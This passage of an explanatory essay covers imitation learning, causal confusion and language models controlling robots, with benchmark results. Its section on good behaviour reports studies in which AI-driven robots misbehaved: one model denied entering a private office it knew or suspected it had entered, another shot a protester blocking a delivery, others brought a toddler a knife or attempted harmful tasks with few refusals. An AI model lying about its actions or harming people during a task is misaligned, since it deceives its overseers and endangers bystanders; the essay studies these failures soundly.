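Planning several movements at once can prevent this, as can learning from more varied demonstrations. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors. These results describe worst cases, and when Foster and colleagues trained a copier to control a simulated walking robot, it did no worse on longer walks. The proof also assumes that the copier has no information about how the system responds to its movements, which it could in principle learn from a physics simulator.

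### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A copier can also learn the right action for the wrong reason. Imagine a neural network that learns to drive from video of a human driver, and the video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it has no signal to start braking. A network trained on the same video with the dashboard covered would have to respond to pedestrians instead, and would drive better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives this example and uses "causal confusion" for cases where a copier fails because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions.

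In ordinary machine learning, extra information rarely does this much harm. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than networks without it. But when they drove, they covered only a little over half as much distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied a lot.

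To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could ignore any chosen part of its input. They then had it act while ignoring different parts and kept the version that scored best. In a second method, they instead asked an expert about the situations where the versions disagreed most, which took far fewer questions than DAgger. Both methods rely on intervention, and both worked in games and simulations.

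Robots still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as a persistent risk of imitation learning, though it notes that some researchers explain such failures differently. Its examples include general-purpose robot models that associate movements with a particular camera angle and ignore their instructions. The known fixes either address only one version of the problem or require an expert to keep answering questions, which is expensive.

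Models trained on robot data have this trouble, despite having physical experience that language models lack, partly because most of that experience comes from actions someone else chose. Google's RT-2, for example, learned to move an arm from jobs that human operators had steered the robots through, so it was effectively learning by watching.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to explain a related problem with models that predict sequences. One of two boxes contains a prize, and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and the results, but the records do not include what the expert knew. In the records, the opened box always contains the prize.

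When the model plays, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box. In the notation above, this is P(prize | open box 1), which is 1 because the expert knows where the prize is and would open box 1 only if the prize were there. The correct probability for the model's own choice is P(prize | do(open box 1)), which is 1/2.

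This mistake can prevent a model from learning. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines over 20 rounds. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the model was based on an expert who usually chose the best one. They compared two versions of the model and show three runs of each. The version that took its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best settled on a bad machine in two of its three runs. The version that treated its choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

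A language model may do something similar when it reads back its own guess as if a knowledgeable person had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the surrounding text makes clear what the writer knew. Their method for training the effect away needs an expert who can respond to the model's choices as it makes them. They did not know how to remove the effect using only recorded demonstrations.

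### The kitten experiment

People seem to be able to tell their own actions from other events. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, and Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why we can't tickle ourselves. One experiment tested whether animals need to make their own movements to learn to see.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reported on ten pairs of kittens they had raised mostly in the dark. For a few hours a day, they put each pair into a round enclosure with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness connected to a small basket, which carried the other kitten through the same movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface, and to avoid the apparent drop on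 a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a floor just below one side and far below the other. The kittens that rode in the basket did neither, although they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light.

Held concluded that developing a perceptual ability requires self-produced movement. But later researchers found the kitten study particularly hard to replicate, according to *Rediscovering Richard Held*. Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention. They showed racing toy cars to some kittens that couldn't walk around, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to judge depth. Kittens that had the same amount of light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The kittens that learned were still active in a way, since they could move their heads and choose what to look at.

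Held's experiments with people had clearer results. Participants wore prisms that tilted or bent what they saw. Those who walked around adapted to the distortion much more than those pushed along the same route in a wheelchair or cart. But other researchers found that people could adapt to some distortions without moving at all. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded that movement mattered "only because it allows for certain kinds of information to be registered".

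The kitten experiment is limited evidence about machines, because both kittens in each pair had a body and a full set of senses. The passive kitten lacked control over what it saw, and software can have that kind of control in a video game. Kittens also have few other ways to learn about depth, whereas developers can train a network on photographs labelled with measured distances.

### Learning to experiment by reading

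These arguments seem to put a model that has only read and watched at a disadvantage. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist known for the theory behind the do notation, has argued that systems trained only on data cannot reason about actions and experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could learn to be a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments, and then run new ones.

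One experiment used a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The influences changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a particular variable as large as possible. A neural network learned to copy the expert from recorded episodes, without acting itself.

In the training episodes, D never influenced E. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and used it to increase E, earning close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simple rules of thumb or choices based on correlations. It could not have memorised this connection from the training data. It had learned a way of finding connections, but it still had to act during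 the test, because observing the new world was not enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four examples of someone experimenting to find the answer, which was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then experiment correctly when the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Chinchilla is an old model, and the researchers had picked examples that worked well, so the result is better evidence that language models can do this than of how reliably they do it.

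The explanation is that a passive learner may still have data about interventions. The results of an experiment are still data about an intervention when the learner only reads about them. The internet has many reports of people changing one thing and seeing what happened, in scientific articles, accounts of fixing software and probably comments on recipes.

Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to have more robust causal strategies than models that only learn passively. The worlds in their study were small, with few possible experiments, and the network had the right controls for each variable. A kitchen has many more things to vary, and someone first has to think of properties such as slipperiness as variables to test.

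### Places to act without a body

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers on reinforcement learning, make a general case for learning by acting in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI is leaving an "era of human data", in which models mostly imitate people. In their view, imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably can't, on its own, produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because existing data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They expect the next systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

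Silver and Sutton describe agents that would learn continuously for months or years, whereas the chatbots of the time started afresh with each conversation. The agents would act on their surroundings directly as well as talking to people, and would learn from the consequences. If people judged an agent's cake recipes only by reading them, the agent would be limited to recipes that already sound good to them. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone bake the cake and report whether it was tasty. The agents could also build a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change in response to their actions, and use it to plan.

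Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved on from each theory by testing its predictions against the world. Without such tests, Silver and Sutton write, even a sophisticated agent would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

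Silver and Sutton's main example of learning by acting is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system with no body. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the previous ones. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also point out that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, discovered strategies that changed how people play.

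Software can be an even better place to intervene than a kitchen. If an agent suspects that a line of code is causing a crash, it can change that line, keep everything else the same and run the program again. A cook who drops a glass can't return to that moment to test whether a firmer grip would have held it. Games also let an agent replay a position with a different move, and get into bad positions as often as it needs to learn how to recover.

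A proof checker identifies which of an agent's steps are wrong, so the agent needn't take its own output as evidence, but it doesn't reveal what causes what. On the web, an agent can randomly assign visitors to one of two versions of a page and see which version gets more use. This is a real intervention on people in the physical world, though the agent can't reset them for another try.

Acting teaches an agent mostly about the environment it acts in. An agent that debugs code for a million hours won't learn how slippery a wet glass is. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems never moved from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. They want future agents to control telescopes and laboratory robots, which would give those agents access to physical experiments through a computer. Learning from physical experience would also be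 slower. If AI designs a drug, people still have to test it in trials that can't finish overnight, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself.

### From interaction to a body

Neuroscientists disagree about how much AI needs a body. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University says that AI is "certainly missing embodiment" and may struggle to generalise well without it. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London is partly inclined to agree, but thinks an AI might need only goals and a sufficiently realistic digital world to interact with.

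The argument from intervention supports Gallego's condition. A learner needs some interaction whenever its records omit a confounder and contain no relevant experiments, and it often needs its own mistakes corrected. The mathematics does not require this interaction to be physical, since the variable X could be a grip or a line of code. Ma and Narayanan also accept that understanding cause and effect requires interaction, but they deny that it requires a body.

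This is an argument for a body only if the thing to be learned concerns how physical objects behave, and the learner can't get it from other people's experiments, a good enough simulation, or asking someone else to try it. Individual facts often don't meet both conditions. Someone would have to handle the glasses, but the cooking model could ask a cook to toss a coin before picking up each one for a week, and the answer would be just as good as if the model had held them itself.

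The premise is more plausible for skills. A cook can report which grip works better, but the model needs correction in the situations its own clumsy movements would lead to, and the cook can't easily get into those. Finding them requires running the model on a physical robot or an accurate simulation of one. The case for a body is strongest for fine motor control, since the results on continuous movement suggest that small errors can matter more there than in text. Even then, the model needs the robot while it is learning the skill, which is a much weaker requirement than having a body of its own.

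## Can models built without a body control one?

The history of robotics also suggests that fine motor control will be the most difficult part. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, Moravec attributed it to seeing and moving having evolved over a far longer period than abstract reasoning.

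If the paradox applies to language models, a model without a body should be able to explain how to fold a towel but fail to fold one with robot arms. A strict test would be to train a model on text and images, but no data from robots, and then connect it to a robot it has never controlled. To pass, the model would have to operate any robot at least as well as a person operating the same robot by remote control. Because both use the same hardware, if neither can thread a needle with a particular gripper, we should attribute the failure to the gripper rather than the model.

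No model came close to passing in 2022. In April of that year, Google released SayCan, which used a language model to break a job into steps. Such a model could work out that cleaning up a spill required a rag, not a placemat, but other software had to make a robot pick up the rag (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

OpenAI released the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within weeks people had used it to slice cucumbers, drive a car around a parking lot and paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Haoxiang You, a PhD student at Yale, told Williams that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people", though he called the model "not very useful" at present. Videos of tasks like these show a model at its best (the bridge took five attempts), so experiments that count failures are more informative.

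### From instructions to movements

A VLA turns each camera picture straight into a movement, whereas a general-purpose model usually controls a robot through functions that someone else has written. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Software sends the model the task, a description of the robot, pictures from three cameras and the current position of each arm. The model replies with a target position, orientation and opening width for one or both grippers. Conventional software then calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper there (inverse kinematics) and moves the arm. The model receives new pictures and a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target, then chooses another target. It can do this up to 100 times per attempt. Zhang and colleagues left out ready-made functions for picking up or placing an object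 because those would have solved part of the task for the model.

A model can also write a program to control a robot. To pick up a cup, the program might find the cup in the picture, calculate its position, and call functions that move the gripper there and close it. The model runs the program, checks the result and revises the code, much as it would fix any other software.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could use both methods on physical two-armed robots. The five tasks, which included assembling parts, throwing at a target and folding a towel, had eight versions in total. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of them, but needed tens of minutes and tens of dollars. In simulation, Berman and colleagues found that models were more reliable when they wrote or trained a controller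 and then directed it than when they chose each small movement themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that the models in that study fully completed at most 5.5% of attempts when they controlled an arm directly.

Both methods depend on the model seeing what happened. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, covers tests on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, its success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average attempt lengthened from about 33 minutes to 58. In a separate test of putting blocks into a box, the full system succeeded with all four layouts. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded with two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

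Restricting the model to ready-made movements can make it perform worse. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection test when it worked from camera images, while conventional control software succeeded in 30%. When Astra had to choose from a list of predefined movements based on a text description, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts, on an easier test. So Astra was evidently doing more than the model in SayCan, which named the steps of a job.

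### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's Project Fetch comes closest to the strict test, because people and models used the same kind of robot. In the first experiment, in August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none with much robotics experience, into two teams (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own control program, and finally with a program that ran without human steering. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's model, and the other had only the internet.

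The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, where the other team believed some wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint. With only two teams, much of the difference could come from who was on them.

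Claude could not have done the job alone at that point. Before the experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report that Claude Opus 4.7 got much further without help. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Four of the tasks were ones that both human teams had finished:

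| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

These tasks were mostly programming, such as reading the camera or working out where the robot had been. Ilie and colleagues point out that none involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control.

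The model failed to fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. The volunteers' own programs had failed in the same way, though a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked. After some practice, people using the manufacturer's controller could nudge the ball back, because they quickly saw when it rolled off course and adjusted. People therefore did better at the part of the job most like remote control, while the model was at least ten times faster at each programming task that a team had completed.

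### Simulated arms and real ones

RoboDojo is a public benchmark with 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) explains that an attempt counts as a success only if it meets the whole goal, while a separate score gives partial credit. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at every task, 2,100 in all, and compared it with the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. Astra came first, ahead of DM0.5, the best of the specialised models.

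| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra's success rate | DM0.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average of the five groups | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra led in only two of the five groups. Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would have averaged 23.7% and Astra 20.4%, so the overall result depends on how much weight we give tasks that specialised models can hardly do.

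Results on individual tasks differed even more. Astra succeeded in 40% of its attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, while the specialised models never succeeded. In a task based on mahjong, Astra picked out the correct tile in at least one attempt but never completed the task, while a VLA called GalaxeaVLA completed it 90% of the time. When building a tower, Astra knocked it over while reaching for the next block. 新智元 describes a similar pattern on RoboColiseum, where four leading general-purpose models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at tasks such as pouring and opening doors. One model recognised a pot but picked it up awkwardly until someone told it to hold the handles.

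This looks a lot like Moravec's paradox, but Zhang and colleagues caution that their results can't distinguish a lack of physical knowledge from poor perception or awkward controls.

The comparison was not quite equal, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised models did not have. But this help was not enough on its own to do well. Two other general-purpose models, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, received the same help and the same software, and succeeded in only 0.88% and 1.92% of attempts respectively.

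A model's score also depends partly on the software that connects it to the robot. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* reports that a leaner interface raised the success rate of Astra's robot agents by 14% while using 65% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Astra's results also vary widely between benchmarks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports success rates of 26.92% on RoboDojo, 18.96% on another benchmark, and 76% on the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, where Astra beat every other method tested.

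Zhang and colleagues compared 340 matched pairs of attempts, with and without one demonstration, and found that the demonstrations lowered Astra's overall success. However, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports a case in which Astra repeated a new task with a robot arm at the first attempt, after a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University recorded a person doing the task and gave Astra the video (*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？*, 2026).

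Physical robots add problems that simulators often leave out. Arms sag, cameras drift out of calibration, and mistakes break things. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real arms after 33 trials because Astra kept generating unsafe movement commands, which damaged the equipment.

Leet and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on real hardware. They tested nine general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six RoboDojo tasks, such as capping a pen, stacking bowls and putting objects in a safe. Some models ran at several settings, and each version had 20 attempts per task with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models averaged 45–48% of the available points. These were mostly points for partial progress, and complete successes were fairly rare. (GPT-6 Astra marked the attempts from video, including its own, which is convenient but not ideal.)

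The stronger models differed from the weaker ones mainly in how efficiently they used the physical robot. Two of the weaker models closed the gripper on nothing in 59% and 64% of their grasp attempts, compared with 32–39% for three of the stronger ones. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so a model could lift one only by pinching its thin wall, and the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it had caught the wall. The stronger models consistently checked by trying to lift the bowl. The weaker ones often misread the gripper and wasted actions regrasping a bowl they were already holding.

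A model doesn't need hands to come up with this check, because it is a small experiment of a kind the model could have learned about from text. But it couldn't have found out that way whether this gripper was holding this bowl.

When a stronger model did badly, it had usually made a mistake it couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. No model completed the task of standing bottles upright. In 180 attempts, they stood up one bottle six times and never managed two. The bottles were so far away that the robot's arms were almost straight when they reached them, and the models seldom found a way to work within that limit. A human operator might have struggled too.

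Among the record-setting models released between July and October 2026, the average score doubled every 53.9 days (95% confidence interval 36.1 to 59.5 days). At that rate the best models would reach 100% after about two more months, so this growth cannot continue for long. The trend suggests that these six tasks will soon be too easy to be a useful test.

Newer models have already improved on other tests. Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, has 16 tasks for a physical two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in 41.2%. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had done neither on this benchmark, and had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts. Soft objects are especially hard because they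 change shape when the robot touches them.

### A humanoid that can't do the laundry

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis previewed its first robotics benchmark, AA-Robotics, which uses physical robot arms in the company's laboratory. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a follow-up, AA-Robotics-Sim, in which coding agents control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The follow-up has ten tasks from homes and light industry.

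A model first practises each task five times, each time in a different scene. It may keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each with a copy of those files. Unlike a learner that only copies an expert, the model therefore has a chance to learn from its own mistakes, and it doesn't need a physical body to do so.

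GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, with 53.7. These scores include some points for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable 43 and Sol 41.

The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and most models usually played a melody correctly on a toy piano. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry attempt ended with any items in the washing machine.

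Reasoning well about what to do has helped these models a great deal in tasks where small errors matter little. The piano and the abacus have rigid parts that move in only one way, so a slightly clumsy finger can still press the right key. Laundry and dishes leave less room for error, because laundry is soft and lies in a heap, and a dish, though rigid, has to go into a rack without slipping out of the hand. GPT-6 Astra showed the same contrast when controlling a real robot arm in September. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20, according to 机器之心.

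Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control models, combines results from many benchmarks into one index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On 23 November, general-purpose language models held the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra and π0, a VLA that had led the index in October 2024, were far apart. Based on their index scores, the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra would outscore π0 on the same benchmark were about 100 to 1.

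Playground also found progress on tasks that need precision, the main weakness in the first RoboDojo results. After a year with no measurable improvement, the leading model's odds of success on these tasks rose 21-fold in three months. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%, which is still less than half.

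The models come closer to passing the strict test's requirement to control any robot than its requirement to do so as well as a person. General-purpose models have controlled arms from several manufacturers, a robot dog and a simulated humanoid, often with little more than a new description and a new set of functions. But the models failed to get a sock into the washing machine with the simulated humanoid, which a person operating it would probably manage eventually.

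### Speed and cost

Williams reports that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time between movements. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* put the time for choosing the next movement at tens of milliseconds, or tens of choices a second. A robot may need corrections at that rate to keep hold of a glass that has begun to slip. The largest version of Google's RT-2 made only one to three choices a second, even though it was a VLA. Some later systems are much faster. Zhang and colleagues mention Helix, in which a slow language model guides a second network that chooses movements 200 times a second.

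According to 机器之心, a four-legged robot kept going for only five seconds when Astra directly controlled its walking at 50 commands a second, because the model was too slow. A walking robot can fall if its commands arrive late. Capping a pen allows more time, since the pen stays where it is while the model computes the next movement.

A program the model has written can run much faster than the model. It might check the gripper's position a hundred times a second and correct it without calling the model, but it can respond only to events the model anticipated. Another solution is to combine the two kinds of model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a hybrid in which π0.5, a VLA further trained on RoboDojo's tasks, supplied 85.6% of the control steps and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Astra could change the target, move the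 gripper to a better position or continue when the task was unfinished. The hybrid generally outperformed Astra alone, although Astra did better by itself at sorting objects.

Playground reports that the best language model takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 per completed task on the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots. These figures appear to include failed attempts. The model succeeds in about one attempt in ten, so a single attempt would take roughly 3 minutes and cost $11 to $12, and most of the $115 would be spent on failed attempts.

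This explains Playground's forecast that, if progress since September continued for a year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks, at about 3 minutes and $12 each, without working any faster. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, particularly when two model releases eight days apart account for most of the rise. Even under the optimistic forecast, few restaurants could pay $12 each time a robot put something away.

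Prices may fall too. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, the lowest cost per completed step fell by a factor of 6.2 between July and October, and the highest speed rose by a factor of 4.4. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, gave Williams other reasons to doubt that Astra will "just take over everything" in robotics. Astra reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model in case the connection failed. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, thinks that one large model could eventually do both reasoning and movement very well.

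### Did the laboratories train these models on robots?

These results are evidence of what models can do without physical training only if the models tested had no such training. Playground suggests that the newest ones may have had some. It attributes the recent acceleration to AI laboratories fine-tuning their models specifically for robot use, and offers a statistical argument for this.

A coding agent controls a robot by writing code, so agents that code better should usually control robots better. Playground found evidence for this across 21 language models. Their results on coding benchmarks and their ratings in the robot index had a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.

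Playground then fitted a trend to the 13 language models released before October and used it to predict the ratings of newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding results predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher. On the index's scale, these gaps correspond to about nine and three times the predicted odds. The gaps barely changed when Playground also accounted for a general intelligence index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, was close to the trend. Its average coding percentile was 20 points higher than its predecessor's, but its robot rating was only 70 points higher. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by 7 points and the robot rating by 317.

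Something other than coding skill must explain most of that jump, but it doesn't have to be training on robots. Playground acknowledges that public results can't identify the cause. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it emphasised the model's ability to use computers and to build three-dimensional models of objects such as a car's transmission. More training on such tasks could improve spatial reasoning, which would help with robots too. But OpenAI is clearly interested in robots. One of its robotics employees posted the painting of the Golden Gate Bridge, and 机器之心 reports that the company has returned to robotics and plans to build humanoids. Fine-tuning for robots is probably part of the explanation for the November models, though nobody outside the laboratories has established this.

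There is less reason to suspect that robot training explains the earlier results. Ilie and colleagues write that Claude's progress in Project Fetch did not come from a concerted effort to make it better at robotics. GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge because it did so much better than GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues did no robot training of their own, but OpenAI may have done some before releasing the model.

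If OpenAI did use robot data, Astra would not qualify for the strict test. The effect on the claim about learning would depend on whether the data came from a simulator or from real robots. A simulator can run in the same datacentre as the rest of the training, so a model trained in one would still have had no physical body. If the data came from real robots, Astra would be partly a VLA, and its success would be evidence that physical experience is valuable.

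### Good behaviour in text and in a robot

Models that behave well in conversation may not behave well when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often models would fail in ordinary use.

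The two failures are probably of different kinds. A written scenario names the toddler and the knife for the model. A robot's camera supplies only pixels, so the model has to recognise both the child and the knife before anything it has learned about child safety can help. If it brings the knife because it hasn't recognised one of them, it has failed at perception. In Harnad's terms, its words are weakly connected to the things they stand for. Better vision might fix this without changing the model's values.

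Better vision would not fix the denials. Fable 5.1 may have entered the office by mistake, but it then gave an answer it had reason to think was false. This is a failure of honesty, though a less serious one when the model only suspected the truth.

Experiments with dangerous instructions depend less on perception, because the instruction itself reveals the danger. In RoboHarm, researchers at Robocurve asked three models to do five hazardous tasks with real robot arms. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that the tasks included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts only 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. These results also call for caution, because one of the three models, MolmoAct2, is a specialised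 robot model that may have no way of refusing in words, and a model could reasonably think that stabbing a doll hurts nobody.

In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models a simulated delivery robot with a gun among its tools and told them only to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs. Some people might defend the second shooting, but the first is much harder to defend. Misperception is unlikely to explain it, because the model aimed at the person in its way. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, though they had the same simulated robot and gun.

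## What does training on robot experience add, and can simulation replace it?

Companies that build specialised robot models publish more about their training than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so their results are better evidence of what physical experience contributes.

### How engineers build a VLA

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the internet. The model cuts each camera picture into small patches, turns every patch and every word of the instruction into a list of numbers, and computes how they relate. It can already answer questions such as "Which of these is the oven mitt?", but it can't produce commands to move a motor.

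Engineers then need an action decoder, which turns the model's internal activity into movements. For RT-2, Google divided each dimension of movement, such as left to right, into 256 steps and had the model output a step's number as if it were a word. Most later VLAs use a second network as the decoder. In NVIDIA's humanoid model *GR00T N1* (2025), the vision-language part runs ten times a second and passes its output to a faster network that generates the movements.

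The second network has to handle demonstrations in which people do the same job differently. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and a sponge. Half of the demonstrators go round the cup to the left (−1) and half go to the right (+1). A network trained to minimise its average squared error would output 0, the average of the two, and the gripper would hit the cup.

π0, a 2024 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a demonstrated sequence of movements, A, and a sequence of random numbers, N, and mixes them in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

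x = t × A + (1 − t) × N

The network receives x, t and the current camera pictures, and learns to predict A − N, the direction from the random numbers to the demonstration. To control a robot, it starts with new random numbers and changes them in ten small steps, each in the direction it predicts. Depending on the starting numbers, the robot goes left or right, and seldom in between.

The demonstrations mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records camera images, joint positions and commands. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on internet pictures and text, public collections of robot data, and its own recordings of eight different robots doing difficult tasks.

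At this stage the VLA is still copying demonstrations, so its mistakes can add up as Ross and Bagnell described. Many developers therefore let it practise. Physical Intelligence's method, Recap, trains another network to estimate how far the robot is from finishing a task. If a movement brings the robot closer to finishing than expected, the software labels it as good. The VLA learns from labelled movements, both good and bad, and when the robot is working, the software prompts the VLA for good ones. People also take over when the robot gets into trouble, which supplies the examples of recovery that expert demonstrations lack.

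### What the internet doesn't supply

A VLA learns from the internet what things are called, what they look like and roughly what people do with them. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking the company's newest model to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had never demonstrated to it. The robot made a reasonable attempt but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related public data from a different robot arm. They think the rest of the model's knowledge of air fryers probably came from the internet.

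Robot data has to show how images relate to the commands that move a particular arm. It also captures timing, such as how long a heavy arm takes to stop, and what happens when a gripper closes slightly off centre.

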